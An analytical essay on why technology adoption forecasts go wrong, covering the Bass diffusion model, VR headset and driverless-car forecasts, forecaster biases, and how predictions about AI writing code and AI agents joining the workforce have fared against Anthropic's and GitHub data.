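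The 2019 comment doesn't settle the matter, because Waymo's staff advise its cars rather than drive them. Brooks also seems to have overestimated how much help the cars need. He wrote that people were believed to step in every few miles, but California's later figures show one stop for assistance every 206 miles. His complaint about drop-offs is stronger, since the prediction did require them to be at arbitrary locations. Still, Waymo's service is much closer to that than to the fixed stops, like bus stops, in his earlier item. On an ordinary reading, the 2032 prediction was too pessimistic.

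Brooks reads another prediction loosely. He counts large language models as something "beyond deep learning", which is generous because they are deep neural networks, as he explains on the same page. In both cases the reading he chose helps his score.

Elsewhere he grades his own predictions harshly. Chatbots can now hold long spoken conversations, but he marks his prediction about them as too optimistic because they lack the kind of lasting memory he meant. His electric-car prediction will formally come true on 1 January 2027, yet he already calls it a mistake. Even so, an outside judge would be more convincing.

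The 2020 scorecard gives NET 2022 for the first limited taxi service and the 2026 scorecard gives NET 2021, although Brooks says he has never changed the original text. The difference hardly affects the score, because Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in 2020, before either date, and the first paid service in San Francisco began in 2022, which is consistent with both. Whether Phoenix's suburbs count as a major city matters more. Brooks had already rejected an earlier trial in one of them, Chandler, partly because he didn't count it as a major city and partly because the taxis stopped running when it rained.

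### What the underestimated products had in common

Falling prices helped mobile phones spread. The average monthly bill in the US fell from $185 in 1984 to $39.43 in 1999, according to *The Development of Cellular Phones*. Forecasters in the early 1980s had reason to expect prices to rise, because AT&T estimated that the FCC, by dividing up and cutting the available frequencies, had raised the cost of serving each user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the phone. But low prices aren't enough to ensure adoption, since phone makers gave VR viewers away and few people kept using them. Falling prices aren't always necessary either, since IDTechEx got smartwatch numbers roughly right while wrongly expecting prices to fall.

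New uses also helped some products exceed their forecasts. The first mobile phones were car phones, which people called to reach whoever was in the car, according to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*. A pocket phone reaches a particular person anywhere, so nearly everyone might want one. AT&T got a much better estimate of demand once it asked about that product. It reported that more than half of American households would be interested in a small phone they could carry almost anywhere (AT&T, 1991), and about a decade later nearly half of the population had a mobile phone. But new uses don't always lead to wide adoption, since VR headset sales stayed low even after people began using them for fitness games, which few had expected.

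Some products become more valuable as more people use them. This fits the internet well, because each new shop or website gave people another reason to go online. It fits mobile phones less well, because the first mobile customer could already call every ordinary telephone in the country. Forecasters also underestimated wireless earphones, which work just as well if nobody else owns a pair. The same effect can also keep a product's user base small. A virtual meeting room is of little use when nobody else has a headset, and Meta closed its own.

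Existing infrastructure can speed up adoption, as phone lines did for the early internet. But mobile phones spread even though American operators had to build about 60,000 cell sites by 1998. The ITU observed in 1999 that mobile networks were a quick way to provide missing infrastructure in poor countries. Early mobile internet services, by contrast, ran on existing networks but often sold worse than expected, perhaps because phones had small screens and data was slow and expensive. In 2001 the industry was still waiting for a sudden upturn in wireless data's growth, according to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*.

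None of these conditions separates the underestimated products from the failures. For mobile phones, a better clue was the waiting list. Before cellular networks, New York and its suburbs had enough radio channels for only about 40 mobile calls at once, and customers could wait years for service. This shortage kept the number of users tiny, so that number was a poor measure of demand. When the cellular network opened in Chicago, its operator expected 7,000 to 10,000 customers in the first year and had 4,000 to 5,000 orders within a week, according to Gregson. But even strong early demand can mislead. Apple sold more than 11 million watches in 2015, and then sales stalled for a year.

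## Why do adoption forecasts go wrong in similar ways?

Early demand can mislead forecasters because, mathematically, a product's first few years of sales contain very little information about how many people will eventually buy it. Forecasters have to estimate the size of the market in some other way, and hopes, habits and commercial interests can affect that estimate.

### What early sales can't show

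The best-known model of how a durable product spreads comes from Frank Bass, then at Purdue University. Bass (1969) assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought the product, and tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. The model is a single equation:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

Here N is the number of adopters so far and m is the number who will eventually adopt, so m − N is the number still to come. Each year a share p of those remaining people buy because of the pull of the product itself, including its advertising. A further share, qN/m, buy because of the influence of existing users, and this share rises as N does. Sales speed up while users are multiplying and slow down when few potential buyers are left. They peak at

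t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

years after launch. The model counts each buyer once, whereas shipments also include replacements and second units.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, cite average values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q across 213 applications of the model. Suppose one gadget has those values and an eventual market of 10 million people. Another has the same q, but its p is only 0.003 and its market is 100 million. The equation gives these sales rates, in millions a year:

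| Years after launch | Market of 10 million | Market of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 7.5 |

After two years the gadgets have about 850,000 and 890,000 owners, a difference of 5 per cent. Real sales figures are rarely accurate enough to detect a difference that small. IDC, for example, once lowered its estimate of a year's headset shipments by 17 per cent within three months. Yet one gadget's market is ten times the size of the other's. Sales peak after 6.2 years for the first gadget and 12.6 years for the second.

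Early sales look alike in the two markets because the sales rate at launch is p times m, which is 0.3 million in both cases. Sales then grow at a rate of about q − p, or 35 per cent a year in the small market and 38 per cent in the large one. A small market with a high p therefore starts out much like a large market with a low p. The two can be told apart only when growth slows, and by the time the slowdown is obvious, sales in the small market are close to their peak.

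In this example, a forecaster who has to guess between 10 million and 100 million could as easily be ten times too low as ten times too high, so there is no reason to expect the error to be optimistic.

### Letting the curve decide

Forecasters can estimate p, q and m by fitting the equation to the sales so far instead of guessing, but the estimates shift systematically as more data come in. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found this for twelve innovations in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*. Each 10 per cent rise in the number of adopters observed went with a rise of about 5 per cent in the estimated market (m), a fall of about 10 per cent in the estimate of q and a rise of about 15 per cent in that of p. The estimated market was often close to the number of people who had already bought, which implied that few customers were left.

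They then simulated sales that followed the Bass model, plus some random noise. The estimates still drifted, so real products' departures from the model were not the only cause. In realistic conditions, the estimated market size could be 20 per cent too small and q 30 per cent too high. Adding parameters to the model made the drift worse.

This bias does not explain the headset forecasts, because curve-fitting tends to make the market look too small, whereas IDC's long-range forecasts were about ten times too high. Kohli and colleagues call the model excellent at "backcasting" but unreliable on its own early in a product's life.

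### Borrowing the curve of an older product

Before launch there are no sales data to fit a model to, so forecasters often borrow p and q from older products. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) tested this on US consumer electronics. The study used 23 older products, such as video recorders and cordless phones, to forecast sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras, smartphones and MP3 players, and checked the forecasts against 210 yearly sales figures.

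They also gave themselves a large advantage, by assuming that the eventual market for each new product was already known. Even so, the forecasts missed by about half of a product's average yearly sales:

| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, with hindsight | 13.7% |
| The best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3% |
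| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% |
| The single most similar | 64.9% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, from one earlier study | 103.1% |

The researchers compared products on 13 attributes, including price, portability and main use, but choosing the most similar product was not reliably better than choosing one at random. Averaging several products helped, but adding more than five or six made little further difference.

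Imitation had become stronger since the older products were launched, so values of q borrowed from them tended to be too low. One of the methods underestimated q by 0.26 on average, a large error when a typical value is 0.38. With the market size fixed, underestimating q makes the predicted spread too slow, so again the errors weren't a matter of optimism. A forecaster who also had to guess the market size could have guessed too high or too low.

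*DIRECTV* (2001), by Bass and three colleagues, describes a case in which the method worked well. In 1992, two years before an American satellite television service launched, they forecast its subscriptions from a survey of potential customers and an analogy. Managers judged that the service would spread like cable television in the 1980s rather than colour television in the 1960s. The forecasters called the results "quite good" for 1994 to 1999, but they were judging their own work on only five yearly figures, and satellite television provided a service similar to one that many Americans already bought from cable companies.

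Analogies can also introduce optimism because, as Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) point out in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, only successful products have sales histories long enough to borrow from. Anyone who compares a new headset with television, the DVD player and the mobile phone has already assumed that it will succeed and is only estimating how fast. Katy Huberty's Apple Watch forecast had this weakness because it relied on Apple's earlier hits. Academic research has a similar gap. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) complains of a "pro-innovation bias" in the theory, which concentrates on how products grow and includes little about how they decline.

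### When take-off comes

The Bass curve rises smoothly, but real sales often jump. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) found that sales of new household durables rose by more than 400 per cent on average at this jump, called take-off. In 16 product categories introduced after the Second World War, take-off came an average of six years after launch, when penetration had reached 1.7 per cent and the price had fallen to 63 per cent of its starting level.

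One statistical model, which relied mainly on price and penetration, predicted at launch when a product's sales would take off, with an average error of 1.9 years. When it predicted only a year ahead, the average error was still 1.2 years. That is good accuracy for a date, but sales grow about fivefold at take-off, so even a one-year error can make a sales forecast five times too high or too low.

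The averages also describe products that did take off, so they can't show whether a new one will. VR headsets had almost certainly passed 1.7 per cent penetration in the United States by 2025, judging by how many teenagers there owned one, but worldwide shipments were falling.

Golder and Tellis found that many managers did not know that successful products take off, and that their forecasts tended to show linear growth. IDC, by contrast, repeatedly forecast a boom in headsets. A linear forecast will be far too low if the product succeeds, as AT&T's was for mobile phones, and a forecast of a boom will be far too high if it doesn't.

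Researchers disagree about what makes sales of a new product take off. Many point to falling prices. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) argue from 150 years of American innovations that early versions sell poorly because they are primitive, and that sales take off when new firms enter the market and quality improves, whether or not prices fall much. The crude VR viewers that phone makers gave away fit this account better than the price account. If it is right, forecasting is harder, because it is easier to project the price of a component than to judge when a product will be good enough.

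### What people say they will buy

Forecasters can also estimate a market by asking people whether they intend to buy. In a review of the research, Morwitz concludes that stated intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. They are most useful for products that people already know. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) tested four ways of turning intentions into forecasts on four data sets, three about car sales in France and the United States and one about American wireless services. Every method beat an extrapolation of past sales in every data set. Combining the methods made the error about a third smaller than extrapolation's.

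Buying intentions predict purchases less reliably for new kinds of products. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people followed through less often on plans to buy really new products than on plans to buy improved versions of familiar ones, and that the gap widened over time. Forecasters who count every "yes" in a survey as a sale will therefore overestimate demand most for the newest products. But people also formed fewer long-term plans to buy really new products. Many buyers wait to hear what others think, so some who say "no" will change their minds, and forecasters who rely on a survey can miss them.

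A forecaster can correct for over-optimistic answers by giving them weights based on how earlier buyers behaved. Goodwin and colleagues give 0.96 and 0.36 as examples of weights for the two most positive answers. If 100 people in a sample of 1,000 choose the most positive answer and 300 choose the next, the corrected number of buyers is

0.96 × 100 + 0.36 × 300 = 204

instead of 400, leaving aside anyone who gave a less positive answer. The difficulty is that the weights come from similar products launched earlier, and a really new product has no close relatives.

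Surveys are also useful only for short-term forecasts. In one fairly successful study that Goodwin and colleagues describe, students predicted when they would buy a phone with satellite navigation, but only up to two years ahead. The reviewers doubt that people can reliably predict their own purchases two to five years ahead, the range that many forecasts of headset sales covered.

### Which human explanations have evidence behind them?

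The mathematics explains why errors can be huge, but not why forecasts for headsets and driverless cars were nearly all too high. People usually attribute these overestimates to human causes, some of which have much better evidence than others.

Managers' optimism is the explanation with the most direct support. According to the 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues, studies of supply-chain forecasts have consistently found that managers are too optimistic when they use their own judgement to adjust a statistical forecast. These studies covered products already on sale, however, and the reviewers say researchers still need to establish how far such biases affect forecasts for new ones. Postponed booms and redrawn categories are visible in the forecasts themselves, but the motives behind them are not. Demonstrations, the planning fallacy, financial interests and the press could plausibly affect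 adoption forecasts, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

### From a demonstration to a purchase

Even successful products usually take years to reach substantial sales, but somebody who has just tried an impressive prototype may conclude that the product is nearly ready and that everyone will want one. Kohli and colleagues took 32 successful household products and counted the years from the last patent before launch to the first substantial sales. The mean was 8.3 years and the median was 7. The electric knife took less than a year, the mobile phone 13, the video recorder 17 and the dishwasher 23. The wait was no shorter for recent products than for older ones. Among products whose sales had already peaked, the peak came an average of 19.6 years after the first substantial sales.

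In this sample, products that waited longer for their first substantial sales also tended to take longer to reach their peak, with a correlation of 0.68, so years of delay were a poor reason to forecast a boom.

So a forecaster who assumes mass sales will soon follow a working prototype will usually be too early. But forecasters may not reason this way. They may know that a prototype isn't a product, allow several years for the remaining work, and still underestimate how hard it is. Juniper Research, for example, allowed for a wait before self-driving cars arrived, but greatly overestimated how fast they would then spread.

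### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. They argued that people think through the steps of the plan and neglect the many ways it could be delayed. People would estimate better by looking at how long comparable projects took, but they tend to see their own project as different.

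The idea that people habitually underestimate work fits the carmakers' dates, since even Toyota and Honda fulfilled their modest promises slightly late. But the delays varied widely, and Elon Musk was accurate about some release dates when the work was nearly finished. That suggests the unsolved technical problems mattered more than this habit. Companies may also announce early dates deliberately, to hurry their engineers or to keep up with a rival.

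The planning fallacy can't directly explain the errors of outside analysts, who had no project of their own to finish. It could have affected their forecasts indirectly if they based them on the companies' dates, as Rodney Brooks did for SpaceX's Mars landing.

### Keeping the boom and moving the date

Suppose makers ship 10 million units of a gadget this year, and a forecaster expects shipments to grow by 60 per cent a year. The five-year forecast is 10 × 1.6⁵, or about 105 million. A year later, shipments have fallen to 8 million. If the forecaster corrects the starting point but keeps the growth rate, the new five-year forecast is about 84 million. It looks more cautious, but the predicted growth is just as steep and only starts a year later.

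IDC's headset forecasts of March 2018, 2019 and 2020 required shipments to grow from the previous year's level by about 52, 63 and 68 per cent a year, respectively, for five years. As shipments fell, IDC raised the growth rate, so its forecast for the final year barely fell and then rose. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one already has in mind, might explain this. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that forecasters may anchor on the sales of similar products. Forecasters could equally anchor on their own previous forecasts.

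But a forecaster could repeat a boom every year without being biased. Imagine there is always a one-in-five chance that headsets will take off and reach 200 million a year within five years, and that otherwise shipments will stay at 8 million. The average of the possible outcomes is

0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 8 = 46.4 million.

Someone who repeatedly publishes that average will be right on average, but no single forecast will be close. The forecast will be almost six times the actual figure 80 per cent of the time, and less than a quarter of it the rest of the time. Even if the forecasts were independent, eight in a row would all be too high about 17 per cent of the time. IDC's forecasts overlapped, which makes such a run more likely.

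This is a fair defence of the method, but not of how firms present the results. IDC published single figures, without a probability of take-off. A manufacturer deciding how many lenses to order would want to know that the most likely outcome was no growth.

Simple rules are hard to beat over short periods. MacRae compared ways of forecasting 25 technologies that were already in decline. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three figures did at least as well as Bass-type models, an average of similar products or a panel of 250 British managers. Declining products may be easier to forecast because nobody expects them to take off. Still, assuming that headset shipments would stay level was more accurate than all eight of IDC's long-range forecasts.

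### Changing what is counted

Changing the definition of a product category after a forecast has failed can hide the error, so that nobody learns from it. For instance, counting smart glasses as headsets makes the old headset forecasts look early rather than wrong.

Research firms usually have innocent reasons for changing their product categories. Products change, and a firm that still organised its figures around phone-based VR viewers would be of little use to its clients. The new categories also don't always make old forecasts look better. Counting earphones as wearables makes ABI Research's 2013 forecast look more accurate but IDC's 2015 forecasts look less accurate. If IDC had wanted to protect its record, it would have left earphones out. An outsider can avoid the effect of changed categories by scoring each forecast on the products it originally covered.

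### Who gains from a high forecast?

A company raising money has a reason to predict rapid adoption, because investors are paying for future sales. The same incentive exists inside companies, and Goodwin and colleagues distinguish two ways it can bias a forecast. In "advocacy bias", managers knowingly exaggerate a product's prospects to win resources from rival projects. In optimism bias, people who have worked on a product sincerely convince themselves that it will succeed, noticing the evidence in its favour and overlooking the rest. Both raise the forecast, so an outsider can't tell from the number alone which bias caused it.

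Research firms have a different incentive, because a report that predicts tenfold growth is presumably easier to sell than one that predicts a market will stay small. They also seem to face little penalty for being wrong, since few publish reviews of their old forecasts.

However, the same firms also sold forecasts for wearables, and those were not generally too high. IDC underestimated total wearable shipments in the same years that its headset forecasts were many times too high. It presumably had much the same commercial interest in both markets, so that interest can't explain the difference by itself. Commercial interest might matter more where forecasters have less evidence. In 2015, fitness bands already had a clear record of growing sales, but forecasters could defend almost any number for AR headsets.

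Sincere belief could also come before the financial interest. People who start a VR company, or choose to write about VR for a living, probably already expected more from it than others did. To separate the effects of belief and financial interest, one would need forecasts of the same product, made at the same time, by people with and without a stake in it.

### How the boldest forecasts get remembered

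Journalists then choose which forecasts to report. The Next Web's *Why most of 2018's tech predictions were wrong* (2019) blames the demand for clicks, arguing that people "don't want to read boring predictions". One of its examples is Apple's HomePod speaker, which reportedly sold about 1.3 million units against projections of 3 million, an overshoot ratio of 2.3. The explanation about clicks is an insider's opinion, and the article doesn't count how many cautious predictions appeared in the same year. Its examples are also selected, because it picks out failures.

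Claims can also become bolder without anyone preferring bold ones. People who repeated the forecast of 10 million self-driving cars dropped its definition, and those who repeated the prediction about voice search dropped its condition and its mention of images. When people shorten a claim, they tend to cut the qualifications and keep the number, because the qualifications take up more space.

If the press does favour bold claims, readers who see only the highest forecasts could think forecasters are optimistic as a group even when they aren't. Suppose 20 analysts forecast sales of the same product, their forecasts are too high as often as too low, and about two-thirds are within a factor of two of the true figure. If their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the typical forecast is right, but the highest will usually be about 3.6 times the true figure. With 100 analysts, the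 highest will usually be about 5.7 times the true figure.

The wearables forecasts, for example, were slightly too low as a group, but anyone who remembered only the boldest, from ABI Research, would think they had been nearly three times too high.

Attention to particular products has the same effect. Imagine ten new gadgets that will each sell 10 million units. Analysts forecast 5 million for half of them and 20 million for the rest, so they are as often too low by a factor of two as too high. Investors and reporters will concentrate on the five gadgets with the big forecasts, all of which will sell half as many units as predicted. People will then write articles about why technology forecasts are so optimistic, using those five as evidence.

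Selection of this kind can easily produce an apparent error of a factor of three or four, but a factor of ten is harder to explain. With the spread of opinion assumed above, there would have to be more than a thousand analysts for the highest forecast to typically be ten times too high. IDC's headset record also covers the firm's regular editions, not just its boldest statements, and all the long-range forecasts in them were too high. Those forecasts may all reflect one mistaken belief about one market, though, and people pay attention to that market partly because it disappointed them.

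Before the Apple Watch launched, Fortune asked a whole group of analysts the same question, which largely avoids picking out the boldest analyst. Their average forecast was still 1.9 times too high. But the survey covered only one product, and the analysts could all read one another's forecasts.

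## How have forecasts of AI uptake fared so far?

Most forecasts about the spread of AI haven't reached their due dates. The best-known ones that have are about programming and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. They were more accurate than most forecasts for headsets and driverless cars, though how accurate depends on whose work one counts.

Forecasts of AI uptake predict how much people will use AI, and people may not use a model even for jobs it can do. Fortune (2026) judged that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had been largely accurate about when certain abilities would arrive but less reliable about their effects.

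### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei said of AI writing 90 per cent of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he wasn't predicting that 90 per cent of them would lose their jobs.

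The first statement is a firm forecast, due to come true by 10 September 2025. In the second, Amodei said only "may", so it would be excluded under Mullins's rules. He gave no probability for either, though in the same talk he said he was 70 or 80 per cent confident in a forecast about AI's abilities. He also didn't say whose code he meant. "The code" literally means everyone's code, but the most generous reading is that he meant only the code at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

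A researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked the more lenient version of the forecast, which covered only Anthropic's code, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the forecast was made. Based partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, the researcher estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines the company merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached about 90 per cent. Amodei had nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

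Anthropic has since published better figures:

| Date | Months after the forecast | Who gave the figure | What it covers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | – | Anthropic | Merged lines | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | 7 | Redwood Research | Merged lines, estimated | About 50% |
| January 2026 | 10 | Boris Cherny of Anthropic | The company's code, loosely | "Pretty much 100%" |
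| May 2026 | 14 | Anthropic | Merged lines traced to Claude | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | 18 | Anthropic's stock-market filing | "Contributions" to the code | Over 90% |

The first and fourth rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Cherny's remark from Fortune (2026). The last row comes from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing, as reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

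If Anthropic passed 90 per cent between the May and September figures, it took 14 to 19 months to do what Amodei had expected within six, a delay factor of between 2.3 and 3.1. That is considerably better than Musk's promise of complete autonomy, which is still unfulfilled and has a delay factor of at least 5.5, but Amodei's forecast would still fall well short of the 30 per cent rule.

In October 2025, Redwood Research forecast that Anthropic would probably need 9 to 15 months from the date of Amodei's talk. That range ended in June 2026, so the sceptic was right or at most about four months too early.

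The post also works out how much credit a sceptic deserves. It takes Amodei's words to imply a 65 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent within six months, which leaves 35 per cent for what actually happened. Someone who had given the miss a 75 per cent chance would have beaten him by

log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

where one bit means that the outcome was twice as likely on one view as on the other. Redwood Research puts its own lead at a little over one bit. That is a real but modest advantage, and one forecast isn't enough to show who is the better forecaster.

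### Which code counts?

Anthropic's staff write a lot of code that never becomes part of a product, such as scripts that are run once and deleted. Redwood Research thought that AI's share in October 2025 was probably closer to 90 than to 50 per cent if all useful code was counted. By that measure, Amodei's forecast was off by only about a month. But most people who ask how much code a programmer has written probably don't mean to include throwaway scripts.

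The choice of what to count also explains why Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said "pretty much 100%" four months before the company published a figure of over 80 per cent. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90 per cent or more include scripts and experiments. It considers its own figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote, and because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

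The 90 per cent figure in the filing is harder to interpret. According to Montoro, Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't say how much of Claude's code is used without a person revising it.

Anthropic's two figures for the amount of code are also hard to compare. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much as in 2024. If both figures measure the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Some of the rise may be real, since Anthropic's models were improving quickly. But a few engineers who each run dozens of agents could raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output, and contributions may include code that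 nobody merged.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean an equally large gain in productivity either. Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines a week, while AI adds 9,000 lines of tests and small tools that are worth a tenth as much per line. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code, but the engineer's useful output is only 1.9 times what it was. Redwood Research guessed that the true factor at a 90 per cent share would be below 2.

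That guess may have been too low. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic believes the real gain was somewhat smaller.

### Anthropic and everyone else

Anthropic's engineers are a poor sample of the world's programmers. They get the newest models early, sometimes before the public does, and have a professional reason to use Claude wherever they can, because they learn how to improve it. In the filing, the company describes itself as one of the heaviest users of its own technology. It also employs a tiny share of the profession. GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, has over 180 million developers, so even a company with 10,000 engineers would employ only about one in 18,000 of them.

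According to Fortune, AI wrote about 20 to 40 per cent of the code at most other businesses in January 2026, up from almost nothing three years earlier. If Amodei meant all programmers, his forecast was still far from fulfilled more than four months after its deadline. Fortune understates the miss by giving his time frame as six to nine months instead of three to six.

The share outside Anthropic has very likely risen since then. Programmers made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate. People working by hand couldn't have produced that increase, though a fairly small number of heavy users running many agents might account for much of it.

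Anthropic's record is better evidence of what a company can do with AI than of what the average company does. It may show where other firms are heading, but its 18 months to reach 90 per cent can't be used to predict how long they will take, because most started with less enthusiasm, older software and stricter rules about who may change it.

Amodei made a bolder claim at Davos in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of the work of software engineers. The twelve months end next month. Anthropic's filing still describes engineers as directing and reviewing what Claude does, so the company hadn't handed over all of the work by October. Whether it had handed over "most" depends on how much weight one gives to writing code relative to deciding what to build.

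### Agents that "join the workforce"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast about AI agents. In a January 2025 post quoted by VentureBeat (2025), he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Soon afterwards Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling in forms and booking hotels. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Axios shortened this to "2025 is the year of AI agents".

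Because Altman said "may", his statement could not be proved wrong, and because he said "first", very little had to happen for it to come true. By that standard the first half came true. In May 2025 GitHub released an agent to which a programmer can assign a task as they would to a colleague. The agent writes the code, tests it and submits it for approval. In the sample used in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), about 57,000 developers had taken up this agent by late December, and about 41,000 had taken up Codex, a rival from OpenAI. Some may have used both. These are large numbers for seven months, but the sample covers only programmers who were already active in public projects, so it doesn't measure uptake in other occupations.

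Weil's forecast is mainly about what ChatGPT is able to do. It would be right if ChatGPT booked a hotel room for one customer, even if everyone else kept booking their own. Newport evidently had a higher standard in mind when he asked why agents hadn't joined the workforce.

The second half of Altman's statement is more interesting because it requires the agents to affect companies' output. Programming is the best place to look for such an effect, since Demirer and colleagues describe it as by far the most advanced application of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code).

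### More code, but few more releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, arrived in 2022. Agents that edit files while the programmer watches followed in early 2025, and agents that work alone until they finish a task came a few months later. The economists identified users from Microsoft's internal records (Microsoft owns GitHub) and from traces in public projects, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

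They then compared each new user with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing them with developers from the same year would have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The comparison runs from 11 weeks before a person adopted a tool to 30 weeks after.

These are the combined effects of adopting all three generations:

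| Stage of work | What it is | Activity, where 1 is the level without the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The text of the program | 17.3 |
| Files | Files that the developer changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Numbered versions ready for use | 1.3 |

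Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent and agents that work alongside a programmer raised them by 20 per cent, which accounts for the whole increase. Agents that work alone therefore seem to have added a lot of code but hardly any releases.

The economists explain this by weak links. Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the product and decide when to release it, and those steps limit the total. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage grows by

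[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily more of the earlier stage's output can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that the output is a poor substitute for effort. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26 per cent, about as much as an unlimited amount of code would. Anthropic has met this limit itself, reporting that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code.

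The 180 per cent is an average of each developer's percentage change, so it does not measure growth in the total amount of work. Less active developers had larger percentage gains. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined commits rise by about 11 per cent.

The figure for releases has a different weakness. It covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. About one in eight users of GitHub's independent agent had done so. If AI helped many of the others to release software for the first time, the study would miss it.

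This was also not a randomised experiment. People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, and something other than AI may have changed from one year to the next. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two products unrelated to AI, and found very small effects. They estimate that autocomplete increased commits by about 40 per cent, whereas field experiments had suggested 26 per cent, so their method may overstate the gains somewhat. But an overstatement of that size is much too small to explain the difference between 180 and 30 per cent.

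Demirer and colleagues also looked at what happened to apps after release, using data up to May 2026 from four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since the middle of 2025, sharply at Apple and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source software. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Demirer and colleagues cite similar research on books by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

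This evidence comes from public projects and consumer apps. It doesn't cover software such as a bank's internal systems, and a company that used AI to clear ten years of neglected repairs might gain a great deal without releasing anything. The developers in the study also adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and the models have improved greatly since. On this evidence, Altman was right that agents would start work in 2025, but he probably expected their effect on what companies produce too soon.

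### Why counts of AI users disagree

Between 90 and 93 per cent of programmers now use AI, according to three surveys collected by Dubach. The largest, by the software company DX, covered 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies and found that 92.6 per cent used AI coding tools at least once a month.

These figures are consistent with AI writing only 20 to 40 per cent of the code at most businesses in January. If 93 per cent of programmers used AI, everyone produced the same amount, and AI wrote 30 per cent of the total, then the average user got about a third of their code from it. A user could be somebody who asks for help once a month or somebody who runs five agents all day. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who started using agents that work alone also used agents that don't about five times as much as before, so even people who already had the tools could use them much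 more.

Surveys of the whole economy differ more widely because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, while many other surveys ask individual workers. Imagine ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with 10 each. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff do. Then:

- 10 per cent of firms use AI.
- 91 per cent of workers are employed by a firm that uses it.
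- 45.5 per cent of workers use it themselves.

A newspaper could truthfully print any of several figures as the rate of AI adoption. Most firms are small, so a count of firms will usually give a lower rate than a count of workers. Workers may also use a free chatbot without telling their employer, so a survey of managers can miss use that a survey of staff would find.

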